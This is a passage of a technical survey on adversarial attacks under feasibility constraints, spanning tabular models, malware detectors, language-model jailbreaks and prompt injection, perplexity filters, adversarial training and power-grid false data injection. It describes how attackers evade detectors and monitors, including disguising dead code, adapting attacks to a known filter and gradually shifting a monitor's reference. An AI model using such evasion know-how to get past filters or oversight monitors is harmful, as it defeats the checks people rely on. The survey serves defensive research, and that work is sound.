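| Data | Obeyed the constraints: before | After | Fooled the model: before | After | Both, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 19.4 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 78.5 | 67.0 |
| Bank clients | 10.2 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 54.5 | 28.4 |
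| Incomes | 16.7 | 54.0 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 32.5 |

The repair greatly increased the number of valid adversarial examples on all three datasets, even though it led the model to classify some records correctly again. On the bank and income data, more than 40% of the records still broke a constraint after the repair.

### Passing learned rules without being possible

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran CaFA with Valiant-style rules instead of denial constraints. The table shows, for each set of rules, the percentage of records for which the full attack, including the optional stage, found an example that fooled the model and satisfied those rules.

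| Data | Valiant-style rules | Denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 87.6 | 58.5 |
| Bank clients | 87.8 | 27.3 |
| Incomes | 83.2 | 32.4 |

On the bank data, the attack appears more than three times as successful under the Valiant-style rules, probably because those rules exclude so little. All of them together, about 51,000 rules, caught only 7.9% of the errors planted in the bank records, so an example that satisfies them may still be impossible. But the planted errors were random violations of four handwritten rules, so the 7.9% figure doesn't show how many adversarial examples are impossible.

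The phishing result also bears on Sheatsley and colleagues' claim that domain constraints make models more robust. Their best attacks succeeded on 60% of phishing records under Valiant-style rules, compared with 87.6% for CaFA. Much of the robustness they measured seems to be due to their attacks being weaker. But rules that miss most errors are also a poor test of how much the real constraints protect a model.

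Denial constraints also miss some rules. They can compare values but not add them, so they can't directly express the requirement that two percentages total no more than 100.

### From a consistent list to a real object

Suppose a network record summarises two connections and lists a total of 900 bytes, an average of 450, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 600. The record passes two obvious checks, since the average equals the total divided by the count and lies between the minimum and the maximum. But one connection must have carried 100 bytes and the other 600, which makes 700, so no sequence of packets could produce this record.

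A further rule could catch that mistake. Other requirements, such as that altered malware must still work, are harder to express because the features don't contain the necessary information. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore state the requirements for the real object, as four conditions that an attack's designer should define in advance:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes to the object, such as adding code without removing any.
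- Preserved semantics: the altered object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the condition is that both pass the same set of tests.
- Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually requires human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive any automatic cleaning that takes place before classification, such as noise filtering or the removal of unused code.

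Ben-Tov and colleagues used CaFA to choose changes to a phishing page. The changes were to make the page's web address one character longer, with one digit fewer, and to add a function that sends information by email. The researchers put the email function in code that never runs. The page looked the same, still worked and evaded the detector, but the email change would have disappeared if the defender had deleted unreachable code before computing the features. With CaFA's guidance, the researchers disguised about 55% of the 11 pages they tried.

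Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors with all four conditions in mind. It copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one. Each piece brings extra features, so the researchers first inserted the pieces into a minimal app to estimate their full effect on the detector. The attack adds only as many pieces as it needs, starting with those that make the malware look most harmless. The copied code never runs because it is inside an if-statement whose test is always false. The researchers wrote the test so that automatic analysis would struggle to recognise this and remove the code.

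The attack evaded both a standard detector and a version designed to resist such changes, succeeding on every app that the code-copying software could process without an error. It usually took a few minutes per app. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but they didn't ask analysts whether the apps looked genuine, and assumed that code copied from real apps would be plausible. The result is still a reason not to treat the gap between feature lists and real objects as protection, because although many feature lists correspond to no working app, the attacker needed only one that did for each piece of malware.

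*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviewed 53 studies. All of them measured how often their attacks fooled a model, and 44 considered feasibility in some form. Only 11 considered plausibility, and six considered whether an altered input kept its original meaning, such as whether malware remained malicious. The last two numbers are low partly because the review left out attacks that change an object before anyone computes its features.

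Thirteen of the studies used implicit methods, mostly generative models, which learn to produce realistic records without written rules. Their output still needs to be checked. The review cites an experiment in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke domain constraints.

Researchers also disagree about whether an altered input has to keep its original meaning. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that a feasible change is a threat whenever it achieves the attacker's goal, even if it also changes the correct label. This is hard to accept for malware, because a program that no longer does damage is useless to the attacker. But a loan applicant wants the loan and may not care whether altering the application also changes the true risk of default.

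## Text and language models

A language model processes text as a list of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, and its calculations start from these numbers. A vocabulary of 65,000 tokens therefore allows only 65,000 embeddings at each position in a text, and these are isolated points, like the categories in a table.

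PGD can alter embeddings as easily as it alters pixels, but the result almost never matches a token's embedding. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "cat" at (0.20, 0.50) and "dog" at (0.60, 0.10). One small step might move "cat" to (0.24, 0.46), which isn't the embedding of any token. The model can still process these numbers, just as a network traffic model can process a record that is 0.9 TCP.

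Whether an altered embedding is realisable depends on the attacker's access. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing language models, notes that hosted models accept only text, so their users cannot submit an embedding. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, can give it any embedding, including the point (0.24, 0.46), and remove any check on its inputs.

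### Turning altered embeddings into text

An attacker who can only type would have to replace each altered embedding with that of a nearby token. In the example, the nearest token is still "cat", so this rounding removes the whole change. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that the rounding error is often larger than an attack can tolerate. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reported that working token lists are much harder to find than working continuous inputs, although controlling the error during the search helped.

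Even a list of valid tokens may be impossible to send as text. Several lists can spell the same text, since "cat" might be one token or "c" followed by "at". But the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always returns the same list for the same text, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains. If it encodes "cat" as a single token, nobody can give the model "c" and "at" by typing "cat".

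Tokens in ordinary generated text can also change when a program converts them to text and reads the text again. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hidden marks in such text, cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on the model Llama 2 7B. Fewer than 0.3% of tokens changed, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. If the changes were independent, a rate of 0.2% per token would be enough to produce this.

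The mismatch can distort robustness tests. Older toolkits checked an attack's tokens separately and overlooked tokens that merge with the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 attack runs, this caught 2% more impossible token lists than existing tools, and the problem affected 94% of the runs. Together with other tokenisation fixes, the change raised the measured success of one attack by up to 28% on some models, so the earlier errors had made those models look safer than they were.

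Tokenising the text again and checking that it gives the same tokens is an exact test, like recalculating a loan's instalment. Researchers need this test to confirm that an example could exist, but a hosted service that accepts only text doesn't, because its own tokeniser produces the token list.

### Word substitution

A text that anyone can type may still be a poor adversarial example if the attack has changed its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines two attacks, TextFooler and Genetic Attack, which replace words with supposed synonyms and were meant to preserve meaning and grammar.

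A grammar checker detected new errors in 38% of the altered texts. People also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic Attack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The classifier then labelled the review negative, which may well have been the correct label for the altered text.

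Morris and colleagues next made TextFooler stricter. They required each new word to be more similar to the one it replaced and each altered sentence to be more similar to the original, and they rejected changes that added grammar errors. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT, a language model they had trained to classify text.

| Data | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
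|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The similarity rules caused most of the fall. Dropping only the rule for swapped words brought the attack's success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while dropping only the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points. Weak search explains little of the fall. On the single-sentence reviews, a genetic search under the same strict rules succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the original search, despite querying the model about 160 times as often. Both searches only swapped words, so the results don't show how BERT would handle a careful paraphrase.

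Later work confirmed that people notice such changes. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks. The participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered.

### Fluency filters

Some systems reject text that looks unnatural. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it,

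perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p_i )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

A perplexity filter can miss a short, strange string in a long text. Ten tokens with a perplexity of 30,000 raise the perplexity of a 500-token text from 20 to only about 23. The filter in *SCI-Defense* (2026), a defence against manipulated rankings, therefore scores each block of ten tokens separately and uses the worst score.

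A fluency filter differs from a domain constraint because unlikely text can still occur. A part number, a line of code or a badly typed question can be legitimate but hard to predict. Any threshold is therefore a compromise between missing attacks and rejecting legitimate text.

In some cases no threshold works well. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on documents planted to spoil the answers of a system that looks up passages before responding. On one dataset, the planted documents were more predictable than many legitimate ones, with an average perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1) compared with 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1) for legitimate documents. The filter scored 0.548 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On a second dataset it scored 0.760, but a threshold that caught the attacks would still have rejected many legitimate documents.

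Fluent attacks can also pass a filter without being designed to avoid it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds, and it flagged none of them, including the 346 that succeeded. The paper calls this a failure of deployment rather than design, because the detector works against the unreadable strings it was built to catch.

Attackers who know about the filter can evade it even more effectively. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that such filters stop strings with a median perplexity of 29,885 but miss deliberately fluent ones with a median of 23. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), perplexity separated malicious documents from clean ones, but the malicious documents evaded the filter entirely once the attacker took it into account. These results resemble those for loan records, where a check that stopped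 nearly all of PGD's examples did little against an attack that followed the rules.

### Training on changes that no text can produce

Some researchers train language models on altered embeddings, even though a person typing text could never send them. Most of this work aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Researchers alter embeddings instead of text mainly to save computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training with real text as often impractical because generating the attacks takes so much computation. PGD on embeddings is much faster. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) used it to train six models in about 6 to 16 minutes each.

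The other reason is the same as for tabular data. Every text is a list of embeddings, so a model that resisted every possible list would resist every text. But PGD finds only some of those lists, usually close to a known prompt, and a differently worded request can be far from that prompt.

A related method, latent adversarial training, alters the numbers the model computes in its inner layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that uses PGD to find changes within a fixed distance, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that the method can have more lasting effects than training on altered inputs, because inner layers represent high-level concepts more abstractly.

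Fu and Wang tested their embedding-trained models on real text. The table shows how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded before and after training. For ordinary questions, it also shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Optimised strings | Prompts rewritten by another model | Preferred on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
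| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Training on impossible inputs clearly helped models resist possible ones, but it made every model less useful, and Mistral went from much better than the reference model to much worse. Fu and Wang's variant of the training also evens out how strongly the embedding step stretches its inputs in different directions. It raised Vicuna's preference rate to 65.1%, but slightly more attacks on Vicuna succeeded. The same variant lowered Llama-3.1's preference rate to 29.7%.

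They also offer a mathematical explanation. For a simplified language model that learns from N examples in its prompt, they prove that

error under attack ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

Here ε is the largest change to an embedding during training, and the attacker later alters M of the examples by up to ρ each. The σ values measure how much the embedding step stretches inputs in each direction, and σ_min is the smallest. With everything else fixed, a larger ε lowers the limit on the error, but it never removes the last term. This simplified model has continuous inputs, so the proof doesn't cover the gaps between tokens.

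### Where this training falls short

A language model that resists optimised strings can still be vulnerable to natural language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B on altered embeddings, which cut the success rate of an optimised-string attack from 39% to 4%. Natural-sounding prompts written by another model still succeeded 88% of the time, down from 98% before training. Against a version with latent adversarial training, they succeeded 94% of the time.

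A small perturbation budget can't explain this result, because Hu and colleagues limited the number of PGD steps but not the distance. The changes still started from a fixed set of prompts. When the researchers added 1,600 varied, natural-sounding prompts to the training and also altered their embeddings, the natural-sounding attack succeeded only 32% of the time. Training on those prompts without altering the embeddings left the model open to a different attack, which succeeded 88% of the time. The two kinds of training example therefore complemented each other. The 32% figure may be too low, since the same method generated both the training and test prompts.

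The most recent comparison is less favourable to training on altered embeddings. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. Without a defence, the attacks in the paper's basic test succeeded 98.1% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. Training on simple text attacks reduced this to 1.8%, while six versions of training on altered embeddings reduced it to between 2.2% and 7.0%. One of the two versions that reached 2.2% also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 46.5% to 25.9%.

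But this basic test is a poor guide to how well a model resists stronger attackers. Adversarial training on optimised text scored 2.3% on it, slightly worse than training on simple text, yet protected better against attackers who adapted to the model. The embedding-level versions might also have done better against such attackers, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison. They chose real text for the rest of their work, partly because their attackers can supply only text. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, an adaptive attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against their final method, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence. This weakens the argument that training on strong text attacks takes too much computation to be practical.

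### Testing with internal changes

Researchers also test models by changing their internals, without training on those changes. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to designing a building for loads well above any it should carry. Testers can't try every text, so the worst possible failure may be worse than any they find. A harsher test, such as changing the internals, might give a more cautious estimate of how bad it could be.

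Researchers took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, trained by eight methods to forget hazardous biological knowledge, and tried to recover that knowledge with five text attacks and six attacks on the models' internals. The success of embedding and latent attacks tended to correlate with that of text attacks. But only fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, reliably gave a cautious estimate of how well text attacks could do. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 models, it also matched or beat text attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the research team.

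Embedding attacks can be less effective than text attacks, even though every text is also a list of embeddings, because PGD may miss the most damaging list. They also don't always take less computation in testing. Each embedding or latent attack used 600 forward runs of the model and 600 gradient computations. One text attack used 630 forward runs and no gradients, and fine-tuning used at most 16 forward runs and 16 gradient computations.

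All 65 models were derived from the same original model, so other families may behave differently. In a smaller jailbreak experiment with nine models, fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than text attacks, but the results of internal and text attacks were not clearly correlated. A model may also fail under an internal change that no text could cause, so the test can overstate the risk from attackers who can only enter text. For an open-weight model, the test directly measures what an attacker could do.

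## When a feasibility check is a sound defence

A feasibility check is a sound defence if it protects the model from every attack that the rules allow. Stopping only the examples that one attack produced is much easier. Power-grid measurements show the difference clearly, because we can calculate exactly which false readings a check will miss.

### Three meters on one line

Suppose two meters measure the power flowing along the same line, and both read 100. The control centre estimates the flow by averaging the readings. It then computes the residual, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the readings and the estimate. A large residual triggers an alarm.

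| Readings | Estimated flow | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 105 and 95 | 100 | 7.07 |
| 105 and 105 | 105 | 0 |
| 105, 105 and 100 | 103.33 | 4.08 |

An attacker who changes the readings by +5 and −5 raises the residual to 7.07 but leaves the estimate correct. Changing both readings by +5 makes the estimate wrong but leaves no residual, so the check misses the more harmful attack.

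The last row adds a third meter that the attacker can't reach and that still reads 100. The two false readings agree with each other but not with the third, and the residual rises to 4.08.

Real meters are never exact, so the operator has to tolerate residuals up to a threshold τ. If the attacker adds d to two of the three readings, the estimate moves by 2d/3 and the residual is about 0.82d. An attacker who avoids the alarm can therefore shift the estimate by at most about 0.82τ, assuming the honest readings agree. A threshold of 2 allows an error of up to 1.63, and a threshold of 10 allows up to 8.16. If the system had only the first two meters, the attacker could make the error as large as they like under any threshold.

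### The same attack on a whole grid

Grid operators often use a linear model:

z = Hx + e

- z is the list of meter readings.
- x is the list of unknown quantities, usually the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, which engineers call buses.
- H is a matrix that describes how each reading depends on those quantities.
- e is the list of small meter errors.

In the two-meter example, x is the flow along the line and H is a column of two ones. The operator's estimate is

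x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual is the length of z − Hx̂.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by a list of errors c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The differences between the new readings and the new estimate are then

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

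This is the same as before the attack, so the residual doesn't change, however large c is. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't help the check distinguish the attacked readings from the original ones. In the two-meter example, c is 5 and Hc adds 5 to both readings.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this attack gets past the standard tests for faulty meters. On a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker who compromised only ten meters could usually set one quantity of their choice to any false value they wanted. The attacker must also know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker can go further by using up the measurement error that the operator tolerates, as in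 the three-meter example.

Bi and Zhang (2013) prove in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that securing a set of meters protects a chosen quantity from undetectable attacks if and only if those meters alone determine it. Securing the third meter on the line therefore protects the flow from such attacks, because that meter's reading is enough to determine the flow.

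It can be hard to guess which meters matter. Bi and Zhang give an example with five buses, six meters and four unknown angles, all measured relative to bus 1. Their matrix implies that an attacker needs only the meter on the line between bus 1 and bus 2. Changing that reading shifts all four angles equally, and the other five readings stay the same because they depend only on differences between those angles. If the operator secures that meter, an attacker who controls two others can still shift the angle at bus 3. Securing all three meters protects that angle completely. Protecting every quantity in a grid takes at least as many secured meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred.

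### Nonlinear grids and slow attacks

The linear model is an approximation, so a more accurate model might expose the attack. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated grids in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. They began with the linear model and a grid of 14 buses, and set their detector to raise false alarms about 5% of the time. It caught 99% of attacks that changed readings without regard to the grid's layout, but only 7% of attacks of the form Hc, close to the false alarm rate.

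In the nonlinear model, z = h(x) + e, where h is a set of curved functions. The attacker chooses a false state x′ and adds h(x′) − h(x) to the readings. The altered readings are those the grid would have produced in state x′ with the same meter errors, so the residual is again unchanged. Hoque and colleagues shifted one voltage angle by 4° with this attack without triggering any alarms. They got the same result on a 118-bus grid.

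A more accurate model stops less capable attackers. When the researchers used the linear model to design an attack and ran it against the nonlinear one, the alarm kept sounding until the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50% to 100%. Under the linear model, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that didn't fit together.

An operator can also look for evidence beyond a single set of readings. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests on attacks that gradually shifted an angle. The temporal test predicts each new estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. The manifold test learns which combinations of angles and voltages normally occur together and measures how far a new estimate lies from them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each test detected.

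| Shift per step | Temporal, 14 buses | Manifold, 14 buses | Temporal, 118 buses | Manifold, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05° | 60 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| 0.02° | 10 | 100 | 14 | 48 |

A slow attack evades the temporal test because the predicted trend adapts to it. The manifold test depends on the total size of the shift, not its speed. On the smaller grid, it reliably detects attacks from about 0.36°, and even the slowest attack reached about 0.46° before the experiment ended. An attacker who stopped earlier would have had a better chance of evading it. The manifold test caught only half of the attacks that made a single jump of 0.10°.

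The manifold test relies on patterns in simulated electricity demand, which an attacker may be able to imitate. Hoque and colleagues calculate that a false shift in one quantity is hard to hide because, on average, 88% of it falls outside the normal pattern. They did not test an attacker who adjusts many buses together to stay within the pattern, but they cite earlier work in which such an attack evaded a similar test.

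### Six conditions

The grid examples suggest what a feasibility check needs if it is to be a sound defence:

1. Genuine inputs satisfy the rules. If a customer draws power between two meters, honest readings will differ, and the operator has to accept false alarms or raise the threshold.
2. The check uses some values that the attacker can't set. An attacker who controls every value can copy a genuine record that already gets the desired result, and the check will accept it.
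3. The tolerances are tight, because the largest error an attacker can hide grows with the tolerance.
4. The check covers the values that the model reads. If an attacker can alter the readings after the check, or alter something the check never examines, the rules don't apply to what reaches the model.
5. Few harmful inputs remain among those that pass.
6. Someone has tested the defence with an adaptive attack, designed by a person who knows how the defence works, or has verified it exactly.

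The residual test with two meters meets the first, third and fourth conditions but gives no protection, because the attacker controls both readings.

The second condition also explains why freezing the features outside a fraudster's control made such a difference to the online payments in FraudBench.

A system can fail the fourth condition without any programming error. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on real grid-control traffic, using only the message headers, which show who sent a message and what type it was. It caught 98% of the attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. It caught only 11% to 35% of three kinds of attack that changed the reported values. Those values are in the body of the message, so a better model using only the headers would not have helped.

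The same study includes a case where the fifth condition failed, because the linear grid equations left the attacker many ways to fool the model. The researchers trained a random forest to recognise false readings on the 14-bus grid, then used an evolutionary search to evade it. All the altered readings satisfied the equations, and the forest's detection rate fell to 26% when some lines had no meters. Retraining the forest on feasible attacks, including some found by the search, raised the rate to 53%.

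Exact verification is the stronger way to meet the sixth condition. For a linear grid, defenders can settle the question by calculation, using Bi and Zhang's theorem. For tree models, an exhaustive search can certify individual inputs, as it did for network flows. Most neural networks are too complicated for either approach, so their defenders have to rely on testing with adaptive attacks, including at least a constraint-aware attack if the defence is a feasibility check.

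### Measuring how much a rule helps

A rule can reduce the damage without eliminating it. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) measures the reduction for pedestrian counters in central Melbourne. It uses 58 counters, which cover only 1.18% of the street segments, and a model that estimates pedestrian flow on the rest.

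The feasibility check requires the number of people arriving at a street junction to equal the number leaving, after allowing for building entrances, stations and car parks, because people don't appear or disappear there. The alarm responds both to counts that differ from the model's prediction and to estimated flows that break this rule.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model and the alarm threshold. They then used a form of PGD to search for the false counts that would distort the estimated flows most without triggering the alarm. They define the attack margin as

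1 − (worst damage with the rule ÷ worst damage without it)

so a margin of 0 means that the rule achieves nothing and a margin of 1 means that it prevents all the damage. An attacker with one counter could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic without the rule and 4.3% with it, a margin of 0.54. With 20 counters, the attacker could misplace 62.8% without the rule and about 51% with it, a margin of 0.19.

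Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that the rule eliminates at most 41% of the independent ways to alter the flows undetected, whether the attacker has one counter or 20, so counting the options it removes would not have predicted this decline. The damage depends on which ways remain. With many neighbouring counters, an attacker can invent a pattern of movement that satisfies the rule almost everywhere.

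The rule's tolerance also mattered. The model learns how many people could plausibly enter or leave the street at each junction. When the researchers removed the limit on this number, any mismatch could count as people entering or leaving buildings, and the rule became "decorative". The street map was just as important. With five compromised counters, replacing the map with a network that simply linked nearby places cut the margin from 0.39 to 0.09.

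All these margins are estimates. The search may have missed worse attacks both with and without the rule, so the true margins could be higher or lower.

The system also raised many false alarms when behaviour changed. During the first month of the pandemic, when pedestrian numbers collapsed, it flagged 42% of hours although there was no attack. A fixed threshold flagged 83%. The constraint that people don't vanish at junctions still held, but the alarm also depended on predictions learned from ordinary years.

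Slow changes were hard to detect here too. When an attacker introduced a false count gradually over 30 days, the system typically took 79 hours to detect it and failed to detect 26% of the attacks within a week. For replayed counts, the figures were 15 hours and 3%. The paper's description of the slow attack as "effectively invisible" to every method within a week overstates its own results.

### A limit that holds in advance

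An adaptive attack shows how much damage one attacker managed to do, but in some systems a proof can establish a limit on the damage in advance. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives such a proof for a system that plans maintenance. A neural network predicts an engine's remaining life, in cycles of use, from its sensor readings, and a language model uses the prediction to decide how urgently the engine needs attention. An attacker who slightly alters the sensor readings can make a healthy engine look close to failure, or hide a real problem.

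ConfGuard applies its rule to the network's prediction instead of the sensor readings. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and each cycle of use reduces it by at most one. The monitor takes up to 30 previously accepted predictions, adjusts each for the cycles since then, and uses the median as a reference. If a new prediction differs from the reference by more than a threshold τ, it sends the case to a human. The monitor also checks whether the lower end of the prediction's error range falls too far below zero.

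Let m be the distance from the honest prediction to the limit in the direction of the attack, before adding the tolerance. Let Δ be the amount by which the attack shifts the prediction. Arunkumar and colleagues prove that the monitor intervenes if and only if

Δ > m + τ

so an attack that avoids the monitor can shift the prediction by at most m + τ.

Suppose earlier predictions imply that an engine has 78 cycles left, the new prediction without an attack is 80, and τ is 20. For an attack that lowers the prediction, m is then 2, and the attacker can lower the prediction by at most 22, to 58. If the earlier predictions had implied 85 cycles, m would be −5 and the attacker could lower the prediction by at most 15.

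The proof follows directly from how the monitor works, so its value depends on the assumptions:

- The attacker can't change the network, the thresholds, the data used to set them or the monitor's program.
- The earlier predictions date from before the attack.

A separate proposition limits false alarms. The operator chooses a rate ρ, and the monitor then sends at most that share of an unattacked engine's predictions to a human on average, though the share can be higher for an individual engine. This guarantee requires complete histories from at least 1/ρ − 1 other engines (19 for a rate of 5%), and those engines must be representative of the ones in use. On simulated jet engines, with ρ set to 5%, the monitor sent 2.7% of unattacked predictions to a human.

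In the same data, an attacker with a single attempt could cause a false maintenance alarm for 4.6% of the predictions on healthy engines. A simpler check that only tests whether a prediction falls within a fixed range would have allowed 52.9%.

A proven limit can still be too loose to be useful. In one simulation, the network kept predicting a long life until late in an engine's decline, when its predictions dropped suddenly. Because of these errors, the monitor needed wide tolerances, and an attacker with one attempt could cause a false alarm for 65.9% of the predictions on healthy engines.

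The second assumption also fails if the attack continues. Each altered prediction that the monitor accepts becomes part of the history, so the attacker can gradually move the reference. An idealised attacker who did this caused false alarms for 63.8% of the predictions on healthy engines. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the rate to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, because the older reference no longer tracked the engine and the monitor had to allow larger differences.

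Attackers can also trigger the check on purpose. In another test, altered sensor readings caused the system to send 96.1% of cases to a human. It made no wrong decisions in those cases, but it also did almost no useful work. An attacker who can corrupt other people's inputs could do the same to any feasibility check that quarantines records.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors of adversarial examples. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen newer defences, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. More recently, according to Arunkumar and colleagues, Zhan and others broke eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in text, with a success rate above 50% against each.

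Logical rules alone don't prevent this. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023) tested an image classifier that predicts several labels and rejects an image if the labels contradict known facts, such as that every cat is an animal. An attack designed without knowledge of the rules changed the label of an albatross to ostrich, and the classifier rejected the image because its labels were inconsistent. An attack that took the rules into account made the same change, then kept altering the image until the labels were consistent enough to pass. The rules were correct, but the attacker could influence every label the rules compared, so the defence failed the second condition.

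Arunkumar and colleagues compared ConfGuard's monitor with three other defences. They first used one fixed change to the sensor readings, then adapted the attack to each defence. The table shows how often the attacks caused false maintenance alarms on healthy engines. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 70.2% of the time.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
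| Reject predictions with high uncertainty | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Reject readings unlike the training data | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's monitor | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector that compares readings with the training data looked perfect against the fixed attack, but the adapted attack got past it on all 1,000 sets of readings. The adapted attack typically shifted the prediction by 54 cycles, although not every shift was large enough to cause a false alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a low detector score does not limit how far the prediction can move. Their own threshold applies to the prediction itself, so it limits the shift directly. However, the 4.6% figure applies only to a single attempt, and the monitor's advantage shrinks if the attacker keeps trying.

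Even an adaptive test can be easy to misread. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) studied robots that plan by predicting what their cameras will show next. An attacker slightly alters the current camera image to corrupt the prediction, and a detector flags predictions that look unnatural. The researchers then made the attacker also minimise the detector's score, and gradually increased the weight on this goal. In the table, damage is 0 if the prediction hasn't changed. A detector score of 1 means perfect separation of corrupted and clean predictions, and 0.5 is chance.

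| Weight on evading the detector | Damage | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

At a weight of 2, the attack kept 56% of its original damage, and the detector usually rated the corrupted predictions as more natural than clean ones. This does not support the paper's conclusion that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the damage. A defender could also flag predictions that look unusually natural, but the attacker could then choose a weight between 0.5 and 2, where the detector would be close to chance and the damage would probably still be more than half of the original. The test covered only four tasks, but it shows that the attacker must give up some damage to evade the detector, and that the detector is not a reliable defence.

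A learned detector can catch attacks that a fixed rule misses. False data injection passes the residual test, which uses the laws of physics, with no loss of effect, but the manifold test, which is learned from data, catches many of these attacks. The advantage of a fixed rule is that one can often work out in advance what an attacker could do while obeying it. If the attacker could still do almost anything, as is the case for one who controls enough meters, the rule gives little protection.

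### When passing the check removes the harm

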